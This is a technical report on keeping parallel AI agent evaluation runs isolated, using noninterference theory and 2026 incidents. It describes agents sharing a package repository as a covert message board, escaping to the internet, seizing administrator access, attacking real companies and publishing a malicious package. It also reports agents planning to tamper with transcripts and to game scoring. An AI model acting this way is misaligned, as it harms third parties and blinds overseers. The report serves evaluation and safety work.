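# Showing that parallel AI agent evaluations are isolated from each other

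## What it means for two evaluation runs to be isolated

Two evaluation runs are isolated if nothing that one does changes what the other can observe. A run is one attempt at a task by an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can work over many steps. Developers and outside testers score these attempts in a controlled setting to find out what the agent can do. A large evaluation consists of hundreds or thousands of attempts, many of them in progress at once on the same machines, and testers interpret its score on the assumption that each attempt had run alone.

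### One tool call, from the model to the sandbox and back

A run is one attempt by one agent at one evaluation task, from start to scoring. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The harness is the software that starts runs, passes on the agent's tool calls, records them and scores the result. The agent's commands execute in a sandbox, a restricted computer environment. The sandbox may be a container, which has its own files but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel, or a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. A run's transcript is the record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and outputs.

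Suppose an agent is fixing a bug and is about to run the project's tests. The model runs on its provider's servers and cannot execute anything itself, so it generates a structured request that names a tool, here the command line, and gives the command as a parameter. Inspect, the open-source harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then calls the tool's function and returns the result to the model, according to UK AISI's *Custom Tools*. The function runs in the harness's process, outside the sandbox container, and sends only the command inside. The container runs the tests and the harness collects their output, keeping only the last 10 megabytes by default if there is more. The harness adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript to the model, which generates the next request.

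This route makes it fairly clear what a run can observe: the starting prompt and whatever the harness returns from tool calls. It also shows that a run can reach beyond its sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that switching off a container's networking does not restrict tools that work outside the container, such as web search. The same documentation assures users that every attempt gets its own sandbox instance, so that attempts do not interfere with each other's sandboxes, but this assurance does not cover what happens in services that several sandboxes can reach.

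### Why testers launch runs together and want them apart

Evaluators run attempts in parallel to save time. Inspect starts as many as its limits on model connections, sandboxes and processes allow. For Docker, a common container system, UK AISI's *Parallelism* gives a default limit of two sandboxes per processor, so a machine with 100 processors would by default run at most 200 at once.

Consider a fictional coding evaluation of about that size. It has 500 tasks and makes 4 attempts at each, which gives 2,000 runs, 200 at a time. Every run starts in a new container with no route to the internet, but the runs have four shared services, meaning things outside the sandbox that more than one run can reach:

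- a package mirror, which fetches a software package the first time any run wants it and keeps a copy;
- a git server, which holds the code repositories for the tasks and accepts changes to them;
- a log collector, which gathers output from all the containers;
- a model API, through which every run obtains the model's next message.

Two agents can come into contact without being active at the same time. The harness starts a new run whenever an old one ends, so a run late in the evening may come across something left by a run that finished in the morning.

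The four attempts are there because a model's output varies. An agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time, and the score is an average over attempts:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2000}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\sum_{j=1}^{4} x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if attempt $j$ at task $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. Treating this number as a measurement of one agent working alone presupposes that no attempt fed on another. So do the statistics that testers derive from repeated attempts. Anthropic gives the case of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time: the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, about 42%. The multiplication is valid only for independent attempts. If the second and third attempts found what the first had left and copied it, right or wrong, all three would succeed 75% of the time. The chance of at least one success would drop from about 98% to 75%. The average would not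 move at all, though the usual error bars around it would be wrong.

Contact between runs can also change the average score. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history from earlier attempts. Leftover files and cached data can make attempts fail together, and the score then reflects the infrastructure more than the agent.

Another reason to keep runs apart is that agents in contact can behave in ways that none of them would alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a case from July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and together they reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. An evaluation in which this happens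 tests a group of agents, however its members divide the work.

### An exact definition

Run B is isolated from run A if B's possible observations are the same whatever A does. This idea comes from work on computers with several users, where one user's secrets must not leak to another. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave it its standard form, called noninterference. The paper models the computer as a machine that changes state with each command and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would leave the second group's outputs unchanged.

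With runs in place of users, let $w$ be any sequence of actions by all the runs, in the order in which they happen. Let $w_{-A}$ be the same sequence with A's actions deleted, and let $O_B(w)$ be what B observes after $w$. Then B is isolated from A if

$$O_B(w) = O_B(w_{-A}) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

This condition is strong mainly because it must hold for every $w$, including sequences of actions that no agent has yet taken and no tester has thought of. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, change or delete the file do not interfere with some user, then that user will always be told that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done. Similarly, the mere presence of a package on the package mirror counts as an observation. A run that installs a package therefore performs a write, meaning an action that changes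 what can later be observed, even if it only fills a cache. This makes the mirror a channel, as is any shared resource that one run can change and another can observe.

The condition can hold in one direction between two runs and fail in the other. For example, a run that can push changes to the git server may affect a run that can only read from it, while the second run cannot affect the first through the server. A run may also affect another indirectly. Even if A has no direct channel to B, C may observe A's writes and pass them on to B through its own. Full isolation in the 2,000-run evaluation therefore means that the condition holds for all 3,998,000 ordered pairs of runs, though identical containers make it unnecessary to check each pair individually.

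Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition is for a deterministic machine, but models sample their outputs and services respond differently from one minute to the next. For evaluations, the requirement should therefore concern probabilities: for any given course of action by B, each possible observation is as likely whatever A does. Requiring only that the *set* of things B could observe does not depend on A is too weak, as an example in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows. A system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and how it chooses among the three is left open. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on the secret. Yet the system would be allowed to output the secret every time, and if it chose each option with equal probability, the output would match the secret two times in three.

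Timing also complicates the definition of isolation. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) required that each user of a shared computer be unable to tell it from a private machine. He began with a strict version, in which a user's results depend only on that user's input, then relaxed it because the wait for a turn on a shared processor may depend on what others are doing. His final definition compares the order in which a user's outputs change and ignores how long each one lasts. It is still met if one user crashes the machine for everybody. Ignoring delays was sensible when the worry was leaked secrets, since delays carry little information, but in an evaluation a delay can turn a pass into a timeout. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least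 generously resourced setups. That experiment varied the setup and not the load from neighbouring runs, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, if memory and processor time affect scores, a run that uses up its neighbours' share can affect their scores too. Isolation of stored data and isolation of resources are best treated as separate claims, and the first is much easier to achieve.

Isolation in either sense also doesn't guarantee statistical independence. Four isolated attempts at a task will all fail if its container image is broken, and four copies of the same model may make the same mistake. So similar behaviour in two runs is weak evidence that they were not isolated.

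### Why no single transcript can establish isolation

Take two executions of the coding evaluation, alike except for what A does:

1. A installs nothing. B lists the mirror's packages and gets "numpy".
2. A installs pandas. B lists the mirror's packages and gets "numpy, pandas".

Neither of B's transcripts looks odd when read alone. The first is what B would get from a mirror whose contents no run could change. A reader has to compare the two transcripts to see that A's action changed B's observation.

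Clarkson and Schneider generalized this point by distinguishing trace properties from hyperproperties. One can decide whether an execution meets a trace property by looking at that execution alone. A hyperproperty is a property of the set of all executions the system can produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty and not a trace property, because whether one execution is acceptable depends on what happens in another, the one without A's commands.

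An execution here is everything that happens in the system, including both A's part and B's part. The 2,000 transcripts from one pass through the coding evaluation therefore record a single execution together. They may well reveal contact between runs. If B's transcript contains a note that only A could have written, a reader can infer a second execution in which A wrote nothing and B saw something else. But if the transcripts show no contact, they are consistent both with an isolated system and with an open channel that no run happened to use.

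Refuting isolation is therefore much easier than establishing it. Two finite executions are enough to refute observational determinism, a close relative of noninterference, and Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can verify properties of this kind by reasoning about two copies of the system side by side. To test isolation experimentally, one can have B do the same things with A active and with A idle, then compare the results. A reliable difference shows that the runs are not isolated, but a match is evidence only about the actions A tried. Ruling out interference from other actions requires an argument from how the system works, for instance that A has no permission to write to anything B can read.

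### Isolation is not containment

Containment means keeping a run away from the internet, the host machine and outside systems. Most people take "sandboxed" to mean this, and sandboxing guidance mostly addresses it. The protocol in UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies protection along three axes: which tools the model may use, whether it can escape to the host, and which external systems it can reach over the network. These axes cover the boundary between a run and the outside world, but not the boundary between runs.

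A complete network log of a run can confirm a trace property, such as that the run never connected to an outside address, but it isn't enough to show that the run was isolated from another.

Isolation and containment can each hold without the other. The 2,000-run evaluation may be contained, with no packet leaving the internal network, even though any run can push a file to the git server and any other can fetch it. Conversely, suppose a run has its own virtual machine with no network, and the testers destroy the machine afterwards. If the agent breaks out of its container and takes over the virtual machine, containment has failed, but no other run can observe the result. Open internet access usually ends both isolation and containment, since any public site that accepts posts is a channel.

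A measure meant to improve containment can weaken isolation. OpenAI gave each run its own container and routed package installation through an internal repository, so that containers would not have to contact public registries directly. Its agents later came into contact through that shared repository.

### Accidental and deliberate contact

Contact between runs is accidental when one run finds something another left behind and neither was trying to communicate. Claude's use of old git history was accidental, because the earlier attempts had committed their work in the ordinary way and the later one looked where programmers normally look. Contact is deliberate when a run writes something or searches in order to reach other runs. Accidental contact can lead to deliberate contact. METR notes that OpenAI's agents could notice one another's package installations before any of them set out to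 communicate.

The formal definition covers both kinds, since it applies to everything A might do, whatever the purpose. Actual setups often exclude only the accidental kind. Suppose the coding evaluation gives each run a folder with a random name on a shared disk. Two runs doing their ordinary work will almost never open the same folder. But a channel between them remains, because a run that lists the parent directory will see all the folders and can read them if the permissions allow.

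"Ordinary behaviour" also depends on the agent. A thousand uneventful runs with one model are decent evidence that this model does not come across other runs by accident on these tasks, but poor evidence about a more persistent model, or about the same model when it cannot solve a task legitimately and starts exploring its environment. If the testers of the coding evaluation wipe every container and reset every repository between runs, they remove most of what earlier runs leave behind. But while 200 runs are in progress, each can still push to a git server that the other 199 can read.

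## What telling an agent about its isolation can and cannot do

The simplest response to the shared git server is for the testers to add a sentence to the prompt, telling every agent either that it is working alone or that it should stay away from anything other runs might use. This may change what the agents do, but it doesn't change who can read from the server or write to it.

In the definition of isolation, a prompt affects which sequences of actions $w$ are likely. It doesn't affect how B's observations $O_B(w)$ depend on A's actions, which is determined by permissions, network routes and storage. Suppose a new prompt makes run A a hundred times less likely to push a note to the git server. When A does push one, B can still fetch it, so $O_B(w)$ still differs from $O_B(w_{-A})$ for that sequence. A prompt can therefore support an estimate of how often runs will come into contact, but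 not a claim that they are isolated.

Such an estimate might be all a tester needs if the rate is low and well measured. Most of the evidence on how far wording can lower the rate comes from incidents in 2026 and the experiments that followed them.

### Claims and instructions

Testers tend to use "You have no internet access" and "Do not access the internet" interchangeably. The first is a claim about the environment and fails if it is false, while the second is an instruction and fails if the agent disobeys it.

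A claim that an agent is isolated fails if it is false, which can happen even when the tester wrote it in good faith, because somebody else changed the configuration or never applied it. The agent's prompt then conflicts with its tool outputs, and the claim gives no guidance on what to do. The agent may conclude that the prompt is wrong, or that whatever looks like the internet is part of the exercise. The claim also doesn't forbid anything, so an agent that finds an open connection and uses it hasn't disobeyed an instruction.

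The main advantage of an instruction is that it cannot be false. It gives the same guidance whether or not the connection is open. It fails when the agent does not follow it or interprets it differently than the tester intended. An instruction to stay isolated from other runs can also fail without any disobedience. An agent told not to communicate with other runs will still install packages, and each installation writes to the package mirror. To comply fully, the agent would have to know which of its actions are writes, and the testers often don't know that themselves.

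A false claim of isolation might encourage agents to write to shared storage, since an agent that believes it is alone has no reason to avoid keeping its own notes in a shared folder. OpenAI found that, in rare cases during training, agents learned to collaborate through improvised channels. Some had first left notes in shared infrastructure, often as memory or to test some system, and agents that found these notes sometimes inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI does not attribute the notes to anything in the prompts, so it is conjecture that a false claim of isolation would encourage them.

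### A false claim about internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of a false claim in a prompt. The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve secret information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew it.

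Anthropic started looking on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. That is one run in about 23,500. It isn't the rate at which agents act against a false claim, since many of the runs may never have given Claude a reason to look beyond its target. A spot check would probably have missed all six runs, since a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including even one.

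The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag, so only their claim that there was no internet resembled a boundary. Each of the three models involved responded differently to evidence that this claim was false.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. After failing to find the flag on its intended target, it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and attacked that instead, taking credentials and user data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real. This never led it to stop, and in two of the runs it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

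Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then dismissed that possibility, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

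The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 outside machines when it could no longer reach its target, and broke into one company's application. Late in the run, it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

In July Anthropic read these differences as weak evidence that newer models behave better, and it attributed most of what had happened to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, weakened the first reading and withdrew the second. Anthropic showed the tool outputs from the PyPI run one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also cut transcripts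 off at chosen points, edited them and let the model continue many times. When it gave the model stronger hints that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the company, for up to ten more actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic notes that repeated small chances of stopping may add up if they are independent, but nobody knows whether they are.

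How much the false claim contributed therefore remains open. Anthropic still thinks it played a part, and one set of replays suggests that what a model is told can affect what it does. When a line in a tool's output stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

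A true and explicit statement stopped Mythos 5 in one setting but failed to stop it in a later one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag task that UK AISI gave the model with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a public site for hosting code. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that UK AISI found the model kept attempting such attacks even after it was repeatedly told that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. When replayed from one point in the transcript, it began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

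Anthropic's September assessment disclosed a fourth incident that its first scan had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving the target the same network address as another machine. It tried to abandon the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts it explored, and it eventually broke into someone else's machine.

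Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR had apparently not published its findings by late October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document and was written without that access.

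All four incidents were failures of containment. The runs reached outside systems, and Anthropic found no attempt by any of them to coordinate with other agents. The incidents don't directly test isolation between runs, so they bear on it only by analogy. Testers can be as wrong about a shared store as Anthropic was about a network connection, and an agent told in its prompt that it is alone could explain away another run's note much as Mythos 5 explained away its internet access.

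In the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. Four runs attacked that company. If any of the accounts came from one of the other three, the runs had accidental contact through the company's database, although they were supposed to have no connection to anything outside.

### What changes when the boundary is an instruction

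Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) lists practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under these practices, every prompt should state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Boundaries should take the form "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

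This is good advice, if only because the instruction still helps when the tester is wrong about the network. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and asked its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The instruction is a second layer for when the first fails unnoticed, and Anthropic did not offer it as a substitute for a working barrier.

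The replays of Opus 4.7 give some idea of how much such a layer can do. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. When Anthropic added a domain record showing that the company had existed for years, the figure barely changed (67%). A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of that was read-only access. A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. For this model, statements about what it was allowed to do had far more effect than evidence that the company was real.

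Mythos 5 also responded to instructions, but the effect wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message near points where the model had taken harmful actions, saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing in the transcript. This fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Without the message, the model never stopped.

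The original PyPI run lasted 1,881 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have been very far back by the end. It's uncertain whether the decline would continue over a run that long, because Anthropic measured it over only three turns, in a model already well into an attack. An instruction given at the start might keep a model from ever heading toward an attack. The replays tested single reminders, not the obvious remedy of repeating the instruction at every turn.

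Another instruction worked better still. Anthropic told the research model that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could use a command to end the run without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The Opus 4.6 incident shows that this approach depends on the command working in the harness.

### Where compliance breaks down

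The agents in OpenAI's July incident were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must attack a program through one particular vulnerability. According to METR, they were explicitly told from the start to use only that vulnerability, and told that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this constraint extensively and went to enormous effort to get around it.

The second part of those instructions was apparently false, since METR's understanding is that OpenAI never implemented a check on how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents believed the check was real. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but instead of giving up, many looked for ways to make an illegitimate success appear legitimate. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. The dataset covers agents that had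 made contact with each other, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so the share among all ExploitGym agents could be much lower. The threat of detection therefore affected the agents, but it led some of them to take an interest in hiding what they had done.

Violations of this kind are concentrated in tasks that models have never solved. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible by permitted means. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On average, each came up about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. In the fictional evaluation with 500 tasks, a few dozen broken ones could account for nearly all the writes to the git server, and a pilot study that used only working tasks would badly underestimate the rate. In its August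 practices, Anthropic accordingly asks testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable.

Contact between runs can weaken an instruction in the prompt. Once OpenAI's agents could read each other's messages, they received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR suggests that they may have taken these for instructions. If Mythos 5's response to reminders is typical, an instruction in the prompt is at a disadvantage against newer text from other runs.

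Anthropic has since measured how often its models cross boundaries in simulated tasks that they cannot complete legitimately. In one test, the only solution to a capture-the-flag task lay outside the stated scope, and Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, Anthropic gave the model ordinary software and data work that it could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

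| Model | Severely harmful action outside the scope | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These figures are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because another AI system ran the simulation and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic adds that models which acted harmfully because they thought everything was simulated were right about that in this case. Still, the table shows that compliance in one situation is weak evidence of compliance in another. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs.

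Rates are lower in less contrived conditions, but not negligible. Anthropic used a classifier to search training episodes for cases in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against the constraint. It flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. Mythos 5's most common argument, found in 42% of its flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for the violation. An unenforced rule against using a shared store encourages the same reasoning. A 2% rate over 2,000 runs would mean about 40 violations, although training tasks differ too much from evaluations for this to be a forecast.

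### A hundredfold reduction and 2,000 runs

The best evidence for relying on prompts comes from OpenAI. After the July incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate can fall to less than 1% of its baseline when the model runs with the production system prompt and harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A system prompt is the standing instructions that come before the task. The baseline used the lightweight, generic system prompts that OpenAI gives to research models. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes a drop of "over 100x" and names the ChatGPT harness instead.

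Even if the figure is only roughly right, the effect is very large, and a tester who ignored it would give up protection that takes little effort to add. But the harness and the prompt changed together. A harness determines which tools an agent has and how it can use them, so some or most of the reduction may come from restrictions on what the agent could do. Separating the two effects would require runs with all four combinations of old or new prompt and old or new harness. OpenAI also reports the ratio without the two rates behind it, and "can fall" may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

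Agents can also contact each other without compromising infrastructure. OpenAI's agents built their first message board in May with credentials OpenAI had issued to them, without exploiting any vulnerability. An agent could perform perfectly on the new evaluation and still leave notes for other agents.

Suppose nevertheless that a prompt alone achieves a hundredfold reduction in writes to a shared store. In the 2,000-run evaluation, let each run have a 5% chance of leaving a note on the git server under the old prompt and a 0.05% chance under the new one. The expected number of writers falls from 100 to 1. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one writer is

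$$1-(1-0.0005)^{2000}\approx 0.63.$$

Under the old prompt, the chance that at least one run writes a note was practically 100%. The new prompt cuts the number of writers by 99% but cuts that chance by only about 37%. One writer may be enough, because every later run can read the note if nobody clears the server. If the writer is equally likely to be any of the 2,000 runs, an average of about 1,000 runs come after it, and some of them may reply.

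Treating the runs as independent is a simplification. The four attempts at a broken task may well all write or all refrain. If attempts at the same task always behaved alike, there would be only 500 independent chances, and the probability of any write would drop to about 22%, but any write would come from four runs at once. Runs can also affect later ones. An agent that finds a note learns that the server works as a message board, so after the first write, 0.05% is too low an estimate for the runs that follow.

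An even better prompt would have to lower the rate per run to about 1 in 200,000 to bring the chance of any write in 2,000 independent runs down to 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a prompt achieves this would take about 600,000 trial runs without a write, 300 times as many as the evaluation itself, and the result would apply only to the model and tasks tested.

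## How separately sandboxed runs at OpenAI came into contact in 2026

The shared service in OpenAI's case was Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which served the same purpose as the package mirror in the fictional evaluation. Each run had its own container, but many used the same Artifactory credential, which OpenAI had issued to them.

Services usually keep users apart by limiting which files each account can read or change, but many of these runs shared a credential and so used the same account. If one run could write a file, the others could generally read it. Separate accounts might not have been enough either, because METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating through it.

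OpenAI's account starts in April 2026 and ends in late July. METR's account covers June 26 to July 13, a period set by OpenAI, and nearly all the transcripts METR read are from July 7 or later. The description of May and June below therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's account, while the figures for the size of the contact in July come from METR. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own, and checking OpenAI's claims was not part of its task.

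### The first message board

On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it could not do the task as set. OpenAI had not intended this. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. OpenAI's list of key events includes an earlier file from April 20, so agents had been writing to the repository for more than two weeks.

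Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. OpenAI does not suggest that this agent had seen the May 8 file. On May 13, other agents probing the repository began to find such notes, and over time they added their own requests and replies.

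In this report's terms, the May 8 file could at most have led to accidental contact, because the agent had not addressed it to anyone. The May 12 note was an attempt at deliberate contact, and it became a message board because later agents kept finding it and similar notes.

Building this board did not require exploiting a vulnerability, because Artifactory accepted files from an authorised account and showed them to the same account. A security reviewer would have found nothing to fix in that behaviour. The flaw was in the setup, which let one run use its ordinary permissions to change what another run could see.

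The first notes came from training, but ExploitGym evaluations used the same repository, and by late June their agents were using a board too. METR independently confirms this much from one June 26 transcript, in which an agent discovers a board where agents with different tasks are helping one another. A tester who considered only one evaluation's runs would have missed many of the agents that could have left notes.

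Contact between runs also helped agents escape containment. By May 26, agents had used a vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation used another vulnerability to make themselves administrators of the repository.

### Signals that OpenAI saw

According to OpenAI, one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board around May 26, and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan for network services that accept connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. Sustained heavy traffic from agents then took Artifactory down late on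 July 4. While restoring it, responders found that agents had taken administrator control.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the first two of these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. "Missed" is only partly right, because staff saw the board at least twice but apparently did not consider messages between runs a serious problem in themselves. The June 27 alert was about a port sweep, and the July investigation began with an outage. Even after the outage, OpenAI says, incident response leaders did not know about the board or its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

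Security teams worried about break-ins look for signs such as port sweeps and outages. When one run leaves a note for another in a package repository, there is no port sweep and, at first, no outage. If OpenAI had had a rule to stop an evaluation at any sign of contact between runs, it would have stopped this one on June 27.

### The fixes of July 5 and 6 and the board of July 8

On July 5, OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a new instance running early the next day, and it told METR that the switch had erased every message on the old board. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Three attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the new instance failed. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

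Agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight on July 8, and later that day they were leaving messages in Artifactory again. The message board in May had consisted of files, but agents made the new one by creating folders in the repository's cache, which according to METR required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The fixes had removed the old credential and the old messages, but a run could still make changes in Artifactory that other runs could see.

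OpenAI and METR date the start of the new board differently. OpenAI puts the first confirmed write at 16:01 UTC. METR puts the first message intended for other agents at about 23:00, and says that the agent behind it had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create folders, and had then made several test entries. The write at 16:01 may well have been one of these tests. If so, the second board began much as the first had, with writes that were not addressed to anyone. The agent was at first exploring what the service would let it do, and it asked other agents for help only after concluding that its task was impossible and noticing that many of them were using the same repository.

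METR also found a board in another part of Artifactory that was active by 17:00 the same day, and the agent that started the main board did not know about it. Agents had therefore found two channels in one service independently, within hours of each other. When independent searches find different things, there are usually more to find, and METR describes at least two other places in Artifactory where agents communicated, as well as some traffic through outside services. When OpenAI shut the boards down on July 20, it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

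Closing a known channel therefore doesn't show that no others remain. The fixes ruled out certain sequences of actions, mostly ones that agents had already tried, but isolation requires B's observations to be independent of A's actions for every sequence. The first write on the new board came about 19 hours after the earliest run in METR's dataset started. The three failed attempts on July 6 were evidence only about those three routes out.

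OpenAI made these fixes in response to an outage and an administrator compromise, and the people in charge did not know there was a message board to remove. A team trying to separate the runs might have noticed that any run could create folders in the cache. The fixes are therefore weak evidence about how well a deliberate attempt at isolation would work.

Wiping the repository also did not change the agents' training. The internal research model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the first board existed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour came from training that rewards agents for working together through an official collaboration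 tool. These agents were probably better prepared to find a channel than an earlier model would have been, so a test of the new instance with an earlier model would have been weak evidence of isolation even if it found no communication.

### The size of the contact in July

Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, according to METR. METR counted 53 agents and 1,188 messages after three hours, not including files, and 76 agents and 1,953 messages after six. Many more agents joined as OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. Around 95% of the agents were instances of the internal research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, so agents running different models were in contact.

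About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its production systems. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation would score them.

The part of the cache that served as the main board held about 20 million entries. METR worked directly with the roughly 1.2 million that were messages or fragments of files, and examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher. On an initial inspection, fewer than 5% of the remaining entries seemed to come from ordinary use of the repository, and most of the others seemed to come from agents trying to cheat. These figures are approximate because METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that it considers unreliable, and because some transcripts contained tool outputs that the agents had altered. The message count is probably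 a little low because it covers only one board, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory in those days.

Once in contact, agents looked for others that had little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own attempts but would give the other agents information. METR saw a number of these volunteers crash, break or end their runs. Such a failure would count against the model's score, though it is weak evidence of whether the agent could have solved the task alone.

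The effects of the runs continued after they ended. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation, using a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left in parts of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. According to OpenAI, they used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym the next day and later removed Artifactory from the environment as part of a wider rebuild of its sandboxes.

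### Messages between runs at UK AISI

UK AISI's agents came into contact with each other through a public website in late July, during the evaluation in which Mythos 5 attacked a real GitHub project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on two simulated networks. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from UK AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

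One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. None of this required an agent to escape from its sandbox.

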